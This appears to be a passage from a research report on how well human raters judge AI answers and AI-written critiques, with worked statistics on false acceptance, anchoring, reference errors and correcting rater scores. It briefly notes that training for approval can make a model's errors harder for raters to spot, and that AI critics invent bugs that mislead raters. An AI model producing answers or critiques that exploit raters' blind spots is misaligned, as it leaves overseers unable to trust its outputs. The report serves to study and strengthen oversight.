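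Showing raters the errors that experts marked does the most to help them separate true reasons from false ones, but it depends heavily on the experts. If a solution has two errors and the expert found only one, a critique that names the other will look made up. Experts are more likely to miss an error in a long solution. Raters should therefore treat a marked error as known, but allow for others that the expert missed.

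Recchia and colleagues concentrated on errors serious enough to produce a wrong final conclusion, so their datasets are of little use for testing how raters handle a right conclusion with invalid reasoning. For some datasets, they prompted models to insert flaws into solutions, which experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote. Inserted flaws are easy to annotate because their locations are known, but they may not resemble the flaws that models produce on their own.

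### The full record of an agent's run

Some answers are long sequences of actions. An AI agent might look up a customer's order, ask a question, change the delivery address and confirm the change. A rater who sees only one of these steps may not be able to tell whether it was a mistake, but the later steps can reveal whether it was.

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) gave raters this kind of hindsight. AI judges examined agents' work in customer support and data analysis one step at a time, seeing only what had happened up to that step, and explained any error they found. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then reviewed these critiques with access to the whole run. In one example, a judge had flagged a reasonable intermediate step in a programming task too early, and the rater marked the critique as a false alarm.

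Raters labelled each critique as "spot on", as having the right place but poor reasoning (the label for critiques like C), or as "should not have flagged". All three raters labelled an initial batch of 15 runs, and their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewing one run took about 20 minutes for customer support and 30 for data analysis.

| AI judge | Critiques | Right place | Right place and sound reason |
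|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 362 (84%) | 250 (58%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 266 (59%) | 157 (35%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 216 (87%) | 148 (60%) |

Across the three judges, 844 critiques pointed to a real error, and 289 of them (34%) gave a poor reason for it. If the raters had checked only whether an error existed, they would have approved all 844. The judges are models released in 2025, so giving bad reasons for correct verdicts is not limited to older models.

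The percentages measure *precision*, the share of a judge's flags that were right. A judge that flagged one blatant error and ignored everything else would have perfect precision. To save time, Pisupati and colleagues asked raters to review only the errors that judges had flagged, and skipped any run without a flag, so they could not measure *recall*, the share of real errors that a judge found. Qwen3 has the best precision in the table, but on the same runs GPT-OSS-120B at high effort made 69% more critiques that were fully right.

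This matters because false acceptance produces missed errors. A rater with the full record can notice when a judge flags a correct step, but when a judge approves a bad step, the rater has nothing to review. Measuring these misses would require raters to check at least a sample of the unflagged steps, which Pisupati and colleagues avoided because they had hoped to spare people that slow work. They also had no group of raters who worked without the later steps, so they did not measure how much hindsight helps.

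### When the reference is wrong

All these aids pass their own errors on to the rater. MT-Bench, a widely used 2023 test of chatbots, came with reference answers that GPT-4 had written for its maths and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of them and found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference substitutes these numbers into the correct formula,

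½ |0(1 − 3) + (−1)(3 − 0) + 3(0 − 1)|,

but evaluates the middle term as 3 instead of −3. The terms then cancel and give an area of 0, and the reference concludes that the three points lie on a line. The true area is 3. The reference is itself a nearly correct answer, with one lost minus sign, and a rater who trusts it will reject every correct answer and every critique that defends one.

The researchers also edited good references to make them wrong while keeping their style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with people was 0.69 with a human-written reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. Given a wrong reference, the judges mostly erred by rejecting correct answers, although they occasionally identified the mistake and overruled the reference. Agreement was 0.61 with references that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed, which was not significantly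 lower than with human-written ones. A developer can therefore save some labour by having people check references instead of writing them, provided the checkers don't accept nearly correct ones.

Expert authors make mistakes as well. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). If the wording of a problem is wrong, a model that correctly solves the problem as written will be marked wrong, even if the answer key is correct for the intended problem.

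A reference can also be right but too strict. In one data-analysis task that Pisupati and colleagues examined, an agent reported an average price of 400.75, while the reference had 400.7475035663338. The task did not mention rounding, but the benchmark counted the agent's answer as a failure. To avoid misleading their raters, the researchers ran two strong models on all tasks of this kind and dropped any that the models solved less than half the time. This removed many faulty tasks, but presumably also some that were merely hard, where raters most need a reference.

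Errors in an answer key do more harm as models improve. Suppose a key is wrong on 5% of questions, a model is wrong on 2%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model will be right where the key is wrong on 4.9% of questions, and wrong where the key is right on 1.9%. About seven in ten of the answers the key marks wrong will then be correct. Rechecking only the questions where strong models disagree with the key is therefore an efficient way to find its errors, although this will miss any error that the models also make.

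### What a formal proof settles

In mathematics, a formal proof can show much more reliably whether an answer is correct. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. Fluent wording and a confident tone don't affect the program, which would reject R1's reversed inequality at once.

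So far, formal proofs cover only some of what models write. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI, 2026). Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026). A manuscript without a formal proof may still be correct, since turning a research argument into Lean can be slow and may fail if the library lacks some background result. A rater judging critiques of such a manuscript has no reference verdict.

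Even where a formal proof exists, it shows only that the theorem is true and the formal argument is valid, not that the written proof is correct. The inequality that R1 tried to prove is true, so a valid Lean proof of it is possible, but R1's written argument would still be wrong. The formal proof may also fill a gap that the manuscript leaves open. A critique that points to the gap is then right about the manuscript, but a rater who takes the Lean proof as confirmation of the whole text will mark the critique down.

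People also have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question, because the program can't. Lean's natural numbers don't go below zero, so 4 − 32 is 0. If someone enters the difference in snails as 4 − 32, the aquarium problem becomes 0 = 2(x + x), and Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong answer, that there are no fish.

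## Giving raters AI-written critiques to work with

Most answers that people rate come without a worked solution or a formal proof. For these, a developer can have a model look for errors and show the rater what it finds. The rater then has specific claims to check but still gives the verdict. Raters accept fewer wrong answers this way if they recognise the real errors among the claims. However, the critiques can also lead raters to abandon correct verdicts. Experiments have found both effects.

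### Summaries with a hidden flaw

In an early test of this idea, Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Each question had three summaries. A model wrote one, a labeler wrote another honestly, and the same labeler wrote a third with a deliberately hard-to-find flaw.

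Six labelers who hadn't seen the text then each reviewed one summary, with no time limit. Three had no help, and the other three saw eight critiques by the model, sorted by its own estimate of how helpful each one was. They could copy a critique into their list with one click and then edit it.

| | No help | Eight critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
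| Average rating of model-written summaries (1–7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The first row is the most informative, because the researchers knew the flaw was there. Each of its percentages has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 18-point rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Even with help, labelers missed the planted flaw more often than they found it.

Across all three kinds of summary, labelers who were given AI critiques listed about 50% more flaws. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but labelers also found more major and critical flaws. They took slightly longer because they had more to write down.

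### Were the extra flaws real?

Saunders and colleagues worried that labelers might be accepting invalid critiques. Someone who sees eight objections to a summary may assume that a few are right, and labelers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. A labeler who gave a model-written summary a lower rating could therefore have found a real flaw or been misled by an invalid critique.

The researchers asked the people who had planted flaws in the deliberately misleading summaries to judge the flaws other labelers had reported in them. These judges considered 73% of the reported flaws valid when labelers had worked alone and 71% when labelers had the model's critiques. The critiques raised the number of valid flaws reported per summary from 0.62 to 0.96.

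But the number of invalid flaws probably also rose. If the percentages and the counts cover the same reports, labelers listed about 0.23 invalid flaws per summary without help and 0.39 with it. If a developer turns these lists into verdicts, a single invalid flaw is enough to fail a correct answer. The check couldn't measure how often that happens, because every summary in it had a real flaw.

The planters were also assessing objections to their own writing, and may have dismissed some flaws they hadn't intended. But that would lower both percentages, so it can't easily explain why they are so close.

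### Planted bugs in programs

McAleese and colleagues trained a critic called CriticGPT. To get programs with known bugs, they had contractors add a subtle bug to code written by ChatGPT and describe it as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors could test each bug on a critic, and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both them and the critics to find.

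Other contractors then reviewed the programs. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent about 50 minutes on a review, and could run the code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

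Some contractors received a review form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, delete, edit or add to. The researchers compared these contractors' reviews with those written by people alone and by models alone, using programs with naturally occurring bugs.

| Reviewer | Serious problems covered | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Fewest | Fewest |
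| CriticGPT alone | Substantially more | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The contractors mainly filtered CriticGPT's comments, often deleting them but less often adding new ones. The joint reviews therefore contained fewer false claims than CriticGPT's own but did not cover more real problems. Other contractors preferred the joint reviews to unaided human reviews in 60.4% of comparisons. CriticGPT's own reviews did about equally well against the unaided ones, so the contractors' filtering made little difference to overall preference.

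The filter also lets some made-up bugs through. In *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), its summary of the research, OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing made-up bugs.

### From finding bugs to giving the right verdict

A rater who lists more bugs won't necessarily give more accurate verdicts. McAleese and colleagues tried two experiments that come closer to measuring verdicts.

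In one experiment, researchers ran an AI critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, someone reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

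The two groups of answers behind this fourfold difference aren't comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. If the critic flagged a quarter of all answers, for example, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total, no more than a second contractor found unaided. A critic that picks out the right quarter would still save people a lot of work. But these answers had no reference verdicts, so some of the lowered ratings may have been mistakes.

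The other experiment did have a reference verdict. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Seeing critiques of both programs made no significant difference to the contractors' accuracy.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was too weak for the task. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve problems this difficult, while the critic, an early version, had one attempt at each critique and couldn't spot the bugs. A stronger critic might do better, but raters most need help with answers whose errors both people and critics miss.

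### A list of gaps without a verdict

The judges of the *Open Proof Corpus* got more limited help. After they had graded several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing them summaries of the proofs, written by o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model. Each summary listed possible problems, such as logical gaps and missing steps, but the researchers told the model not to state whether the proof was correct. Judges reported that the summaries made them significantly faster and better at finding errors.

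The researchers also checked whether the summaries had biased the judges. They had o4-mini give its own verdicts on proofs and compared how often the judges agreed with it before and after the summaries were introduced. Agreement didn't change significantly, so they concluded that the summaries had not biased the judges.

That conclusion is too strong, because the check rules out wholesale copying by the judges but not a modest influence. o4-mini's verdicts are right about 84% of the time. Suppose the judges were right 95% of the time, made mistakes unrelated to the model's, and then began to adopt one in five of its mistaken verdicts. Their agreement with the model would rise by about 3 percentage points, which is easy to miss in a before-and-after comparison. The proofs in the two periods also differ, because the researchers changed the mix of competitions and replaced one of the models.

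Dekoninck and colleagues were more careful in another part of the project, where human judges assessed how well o4-mini picked the best of eight proofs it had written for each problem. They didn't show these judges the summaries. If o4-mini overlooked an error when it selected a proof, it would probably leave that error out of the summary too. The judge would then be more likely to accept the proof, and the selection would look better than it was.

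### Help that makes raters worse

More direct evidence comes from fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested nine ways of helping people decide whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini was accurate. Their AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim in the sentence, and gave a judgement and a confidence level. Across all 1,918 sentences, its judgements were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters.

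The researchers focused mainly on the 280 sentences about which the assistant was least confident. It was right about only 60.5% of these, so a rater who copied it would do badly. Separate groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of its output.

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
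| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and judgement | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing arguments, each with a judgement | No significant change | No significant change |

Reasoning with a judgement, the form of help closest to a critique, helped the most when it was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Quotations alone were the only form that significantly raised accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. This may be because the AI often found useful sources even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

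Whether help pays off overall depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right about a share *r* of the answers, raises raters' accuracy by *G* on those and lowers it by *L* on the rest, the overall change is

rG − (1 − r)L.

Showing raters the assistant's reasoning along with its judgement raised their accuracy by about 15 points when the judgement was right. If the assistant is right 60.5% of the time (r = 0.605), a loss of about 22 points on the sentences it gets wrong cancels that gain, and this form of help brought no significant improvement overall. If the assistant were right only 30% of the time, a loss of about 6 points would be enough. Full critiques may therefore help on ordinary answers but do harm on nearly correct ones, if the critic is wrong most often on those.

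AI help also became less useful as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, the accuracy of people working alone had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% over the whole set. Quotations no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output, including judgement and confidence, made them significantly less accurate than having no help. Results from newcomers may therefore be a poor guide to how AI help affects experienced raters.

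In the study, combining AI and human judgments still improved accuracy. When the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and people given quotations judged the rest by majority vote, accuracy over the whole set was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the same split when people had no help.

Later work with a newer model had more modest results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people questions that GPT-5-mini was unsure about and showed them its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right. On those it got wrong, the 5.3-point rise was not significant. About two-thirds of the overall gain therefore came from people adopting correct suggestions. The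 assistance did no measurable harm, but it didn't clearly help people catch the model's mistakes.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of judgements about tutoring, people who saw wrong AI suggestions made more wrong decisions than a control group that saw no suggestions, whether the AI gave a label, written reasoning or highlighted text. Crowdworkers followed wrong labels and highlights more often than experienced tutors did, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave only reasoning.

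### Anchoring on the suggestion

People tend to stay close to the first plausible option they see, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strongly anchoring affects people who review a model's suggestions. Over 400 crowdworkers assigned themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family, to quotations from community discussions. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

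The group that worked without help chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked for the same quotations. The groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions chose between 81% and 87% of them. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The suggestions didn't save time, but people felt more confident.

GPT-4's suggestions also changed the overall results. In the main comparison, unaided groups applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotations, while groups that had seen the suggestions applied it to 19.

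The task has no answer key, so some of the new labels may have been improvements. It also requires interpretation, so a suggestion can sway people more than it would in arithmetic. But the experiment shows why agreement between raters is a poor check on this kind of help: people who read the same suggestion will agree more often whether it is right or wrong. All five people agreed on 8% of GPT-4's suggested themes when they worked alone and on 38% when the interface had already highlighted the suggestions.

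### When the assistant is also being rated

Schroeder and colleagues then used the human labels to score the models. Each model scored higher against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions than against those of unaided people. GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79, and Llama 3.1's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' labels were the same in both cases, so the scores rose only because the human labels had moved towards them.

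The same circularity arises when people rate critiques with help from a critic. Suppose critics X and Y each flag 70% of incorrect answers, and their misses are unrelated. A rater accepts 40% of incorrect answers and approves any critique whose verdict matches their own. When the rater has no help, both critics score 0.54.

Now X becomes the rater's assistant, and the rater adopts its verdict half the time. In that half, the rater always approves X, and approves Y whenever Y happens to agree with X, which is 58% of the time. In the other half, nothing changes. The scores on incorrect answers become

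X: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.77

Y: 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.56.

X now scores 0.21 higher than an equally good critic. Even a perfect critic in Y's place would score only 0.65. Yet the rater judges answers better with the help, and the false acceptance rate falls from 40% to 35%. A developer who checked only how accurately the rater judged answers would conclude that the help was working, and would miss that the ranking of the critics had become useless.

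Even a different model, used as the assistant, will give X an advantage if it tends to miss the same errors, although a smaller one than X itself would give. The models most likely to do this are those from the same family as X or trained on the same ratings.

People favour their own critiques too. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, the contractors who had planted a bug ranked a critique based on their own description of it alongside three written by models. They typically rated their own higher than independent raters did. For evaluation, the researchers made sure no contractor rated their own critiques.

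Letting contractors use a critic while they plant bugs creates a bias in the opposite direction. If they keep only the bugs that critic tends to miss, it will do worse on them than an equally good critic that wasn't used to select them.

A related assistant can also be a poor choice when only answers are being rated. A model that gets an answer wrong because it doesn't know something still won't know it when it criticises that answer. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge one another's proofs, and three of them were less accurate on their own proofs than on any other model's. o4-mini correctly judged 81.3% of its own proofs and between 83.1% and 86.9% of those by the other three. It had also written nearly a third of the corpus, so on those proofs the human judges were getting help from the model that had made the mistakes.

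### Safeguards

Raters can record a verdict on the answer before they see any help, and a second one afterwards. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to make their own decision first. For answers with a reference verdict, keeping both verdicts also lets researchers count how often critiques turned wrong verdicts into right ones, or the reverse. However, this takes longer, and some raters may cling to their first verdict, while others may put little effort into it because they know they can change it.

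Just asking people to think harder is less reliable. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people examine an AI's plans and drafts more critically. People who got a prompt about assumptions were the most accurate at telling whether the work contained errors. Their advantage was significant over people who got a "what if" prompt, but not over people who got no prompt. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where annotators reviewed data that an AI had already labelled, accuracy was 68% when they had to make corrections and 66% when they didn't. Annotators with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate, mainly because they corrected more of its mistakes.

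The fact-checking results suggest that it is better to show raters sources and let them draw their own conclusions. For a proof or a program, the equivalent might be a counterexample or a failing input, which the rater can test. A list of possible gaps, like the one in the *Open Proof Corpus*, at least doesn't tell the rater which verdict to give, although a long list suggests that the proof is wrong.

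The assistant should not come from the same model, or the same family, as the answers or critiques being rated. But choosing another developer's model may not be enough. Schroeder and colleagues found that Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (F1 of 0.62) better than they matched those of unaided people (0.44), even though different companies built the two models. It is safer to compare which errors the assistant and each critic miss on answers that have a reference verdict. If the assistant and a critic each miss 30% of errors independently, they should both miss the same error about 9% of the time. If the figure is 20%, the assistant will bias ratings in that critic's favour.

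To test whether the assistant changes how critics rank, a study can randomly assign some of the ratings of each critic to people who work without it. In the example with X and Y, 200 ratings of each critic with help and 200 without would be enough to detect the change. X's lead would shrink from about 0.21 with help to about 0 without it, while chance alone would typically change the lead by only about 0.07.

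If the two rankings differ, the one from unaided raters may be wrong. These raters miss more errors, and if they accept more than half of the incorrect answers, they will rank the worse critic first. To find out which ranking to trust, the study needs answers with known errors, such as planted ones.

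## Estimating raters' errors and correcting the scores

Researchers can measure how often raters make mistakes, and correct the raters' scores, if they have enough answers whose errors are known. Many studies instead report how often raters agree with each other. Agreement is easier to measure because nobody has to identify the actual errors in the answers, but without knowing those errors, researchers can't tell whether the raters are right.

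### What agreement leaves out

Dekoninck and colleagues had a second judge grade about 10% of the 5,062 proofs in the *Open Proof Corpus*, or roughly 500 proofs. The two judges gave the same verdict on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs with probability *p*, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p².

The solution is p = 5%, which the researchers describe as a low noise level.

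That figure depends heavily on the judges' mistakes being unrelated. With only two possible verdicts, exactly one judge is wrong in every disagreement, so the average error rate is half the disagreement rate plus the share of proofs that both judges get wrong. Half of 9.6% is 4.8%, and unrelated mistakes would coincide on only 0.3% of proofs, which brings the total to 5%. But if both judges also miss the same well-hidden error in another 5% of proofs, they still agree on 90.4% and their error rate is about 10%. The agreement figure therefore rules out an error rate much below 5% but sets no useful upper limit.

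The 5% also averages false acceptances and false rejections. Overlooked errors caused most of the disagreements, so suppose that every mistake was a false acceptance, made on the roughly 57% of proofs in the corpus that are incorrect. The false acceptance rate would then be about 9% if the mistakes are unrelated, and about 18% with the extra shared errors.

Dekoninck and colleagues also use the 90.4% as a human baseline for AI judges. GPT-5, a 2025 model, matched the human verdict on 89.3% of test proofs in a single attempt and on 90.8% by majority vote over five attempts. They call this on par with people. All three percentages measure agreement with a human verdict, so they can fairly be compared on that basis. They don't establish equal accuracy, because a model that misses the same errors as the human judge is still counted as correct.

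### Agreeing that an answer fails, but not why

A critique has to give a reason as well as a verdict, and experts agree much less about reasons. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collected research-level maths problems and had each problem's author grade the models' solutions. To test the grading, several mathematicians graded solutions to 43 of the questions, giving 144 pairs of gradings to compare.

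| What the graders assessed | Pairs that agreed |
|---|---|
| Whether the end result is correct | 93.7% |
| Whether the solution contains made-up facts | 74.4% |
| Whether it contains a conceptual error | 74.0% |
| Whether it contains a calculation error | 70.4% |
| Whether it contains faulty logic | 66.7% |

The 66.7% agreement on faulty logic is weaker than it looks, because graders would often agree by chance. If two graders each marked faulty logic in a random 30% of solutions, they would agree on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of them. With that chance rate, 66.7% agreement would be a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.2. On the overall grade, from 0 to 3, the graders matched exactly in 56.2% of cases and came within one point in 89.6%. Schmitt and colleagues call the agreement high because of the 89.6% figure, but graders choosing at random on a four-point scale would come within one point 62.5% of the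 time.

Some of the disagreements were false rejections. A second grader sometimes marked a solution incorrect because they didn't know that a theorem the model cited existed and applied. That grader would presumably have approved a critique that accused the model of inventing the theorem. Schmitt and colleagues expect fewer of these false rejections in their main results, because the problem authors know the literature on their own problems.

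### Do referees find the same errors?

The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions nobody has published. In its second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 specialists refereed 39 proofs by four systems. Two or three referees rated each proof as essentially flawless, in need of minor or major revisions, or fit for rejection. They worked at the same meeting and could ask each other clarifying mathematical questions, so their reports are not fully independent.

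The editors don't say how many errors were found by more than one referee, but they summarise the reports on each proof. When a proof's central argument failed, referees tended to name the same fault. All three referees of one proof noticed that it relied on a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, and that doesn't appear in the paper cited for it. The referees' reports differed on messier proofs. Both referees of a proof about von Neumann algebras asked for major revisions, but one estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite it, while the other pointed to an incomplete definition and some unjustified computations. On a proof about matroids, the referees agreed about the gap but debated whether it called for rejection or major revisions.

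Referees raised doubtful objections too. One found a step unclear that turned out to follow immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, turned these reports into a test for AI proof checkers. They dropped one system's proofs, which had many errors each, and kept only proofs on which the referees agreed. They then used GPT-5.5 to merge duplicate objections. This left 13 proofs with 24 distinct errors between them, and 3 proofs with no errors.

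The researchers treat this list as complete, but two or three referees can all miss the same error. Dropping the proofs the referees disagreed on probably removed many of the nearly correct ones. Raters tested on the remaining proofs would therefore tend to look more accurate than they are.

The overlap between the errors that referees find can give a rough estimate of how many they all missed. Suppose one referee finds 8 real errors in a set of proofs, another finds 6, and 4 of these are the same. The second referee found half of the first one's errors. If the second referee's 6 errors are also half of all the errors, there are 12 in total. The two lists contain 10 different errors, so 2 are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations from recaptured animals in the same way. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everybody to find, since those are the ones that appear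 on neither list.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that an objection is right. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared what two committees wrote about the same scientific papers. Even with loose matching, only 40.4% of conceptual claims and 30.9% of concrete ones had a counterpart in the other committee's reviews. When the researchers checked claims against the papers, claims made by both committees held up no more often than claims made by only one. The check couldn't settle every claim, because searching a paper can confirm that something is absent but not that a proof step fails.

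### Why raters share errors

Schmitt and colleagues report that a model typically adds a single false claim or simplifying assumption to an otherwise sound argument, and may present it as a well-known result. Different models sometimes make the same error independently, so a rater who compares their solutions may take the agreement as evidence that they are correct.

AI judges also share errors. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that submitted proofs to the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The official graders awarded its proofs for Problems 3 and 6 only one point each, but two model-based evaluations both gave them more credit.

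Human raters may also be becoming less independent. According to *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), peer reviews of the same paper overlap more than they used to, even among reviews that a detector doesn't flag as AI-written. It is unclear from the study how much of this increase comes from AI use that the detector misses. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts generally named different, complementary limitations of a paper, while AI models tended to emphasise the same ones. Reviewers who consult the same models may therefore agree more, as the people who saw GPT-4's suggested themes did.

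### Correcting the share of correct answers

Once a study knows its raters' false acceptance rate *a* and false rejection rate *b*, it can work back from the share of answers they accepted to the share that are correct. Call the accepted share *q* and the unknown correct share *x*. Raters accept most of the correct answers and some of the incorrect ones, so

q = x(1 − b) + (1 − x)a.

Solving for x gives

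x = (q − a) / (1 − a − b).

Suppose raters accept 70% of a model's answers, and we know that they accept 30% of incorrect answers (a = 0.30) and reject 5% of correct ones (b = 0.05). Then the share of answers that are correct is x = (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 0.40 / 0.65, or about 0.62. In a batch of 1,000 answers, about 615 are correct and 385 incorrect. The raters accept about 585 of the correct ones and 115 of the incorrect ones, for a total of 700. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

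The rates belong to a particular combination of raters and answers, and reusing them for another model can be badly misleading. Suppose a developer measures a = 0.30 on an old model, of whose answers raters accept 60%. The corrected share is 0.30 / 0.65 = 0.46. After more training, raters accept 70%, and the old rates suggest that 62% of the answers are now correct. But if training has also made the errors harder to spot, and *a* has risen to 0.48, the correct share is

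(0.70 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48 − 0.05) = 0.47.

The model has hardly improved. This is a realistic risk, because the two values of *a* are close to the false acceptance rates that Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured on programs before and after training for approval. A developer therefore has to measure *a* again for each new model.

### Correcting the scores of critiques

The correction for critiques inverts the formula for a rater who approves any critique whose verdict matches their own. If *m* is the share of a critic's critiques of incorrect answers that raters approve, the share of those answers that the critic really flags is

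s = (m − a) / (1 − 2a).

With a = 0.30, an approval rate of 0.66 becomes 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.90, and an approval rate of 0.50 stays at 0.50. The share of correct answers that the critic calls correct is (m − b) / (1 − 2b), where *m* is now the approval rate for critiques of those answers. The two groups need separate corrections because the same overall approval rate can come from many combinations of missed errors and false alarms.

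If researchers running a new study know which answers are incorrect, they can score verdicts without this formula by comparing each critic's verdicts directly with the reference verdicts. The formula is more useful for interpreting approval rates already collected from raters who weren't shown the reference verdict, and for testing whether raters behave as the simple model assumes.

They often won't. The earlier example with 30 obvious and 10 hidden errors shows how the correction can fail. Raters there accepted 30% of the incorrect answers on average, but 10% of those with obvious errors and 90% of those with hidden ones. The middling critic flagged half of the answers and had an approval rate of 0.70. Correcting with the average rate gives

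(0.70 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 1.00,

a perfect score for a critic that misses half the errors. Correcting each group with its own rate gives the right figures, 0.67 for obvious errors and 0 for hidden ones, which average to 0.50 over the 40 answers. To do this, a researcher needs to know which errors are hidden, for example from how often other raters miss them.

The correction must also account for raters who change their minds. If a critique that flags an error has a probability *c* of convincing a rater who had accepted the answer, the denominator becomes 1 − 2a + ac. Leaving out *c* makes a good critic look better than it is, and sometimes pushes its corrected score above 1. A corrected score above 1 or below 0 may be due to chance in a small sample, but it is often a sign that the assumptions are wrong, which rounding the score to 1 or 0 would hide.

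### Measuring the error rates with planted errors

The simplest way to measure *a* is to plant errors in some answers, mix these answers with others, and count how many of the flawed ones the raters accept. Measuring *b* also requires correct answers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI reviewers this way, using 45 copies of papers with inserted errors and 15 clean copies from each of two fields. The clean copies let the researchers count false alarms as well as misses, so a reviewer that objects to everything does not look ideal.

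Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. When a person alters one line of a finished proof, the next line can still follow from the original version, which leaves a visible mismatch. When a model makes a mistake itself, it usually builds on it, so the later steps are consistent with the mistake. A natural error has also survived any checking the model did before it answered.

A loose comparison also suggests that planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together caught 91 of 100 errors planted in ten papers. Barkallah and colleagues tested AI checkers on 100 maths preprints with 109 errors that the preprints' authors later disclosed, and the checkers missed roughly 40% even after eight runs. But the two experiments used different papers and methods, and the checkers ran on a smaller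 model, GPT-5.4 mini. Neither experiment involved human raters, so the size of the gap for people is unknown.

People who plant errors can also make them unusually hard to spot, as in the study by McAleese and colleagues. If *a* is higher for planted errors than for natural ones, the correction underestimates how many ordinary answers are correct. The only way to find out whether it is higher is to measure *a* on some natural errors too.

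### Checking a sample with experts

To find natural errors, a study can have careful experts recheck a random sample of the answers its raters have judged. The sample has to include accepted answers, because only those can be false acceptances. It can overrepresent accepted or rejected answers, provided the researchers correct for this when they calculate the error rates.

Suppose raters have accepted 700 answers and rejected 300. Experts recheck 70 of the accepted answers and find 12 incorrect. They also recheck 60 of the rejected ones and find 54 incorrect. Dividing 12 by the 66 incorrect answers in the sample suggests that a = 18%. But each accepted answer in the sample stands for ten, and each rejected one for five. Scaled up, there are 120 incorrect answers among those accepted and 270 among those rejected, so

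a = 120 / 390 = 31%.

The same weighting reduces *b* from 9% to 5%.

These checks also give the share of correct answers (61%) directly, without the correction formula. Knowing *a* and *b* is useful when the same raters judge thousands more answers of the same kind that no expert will check.

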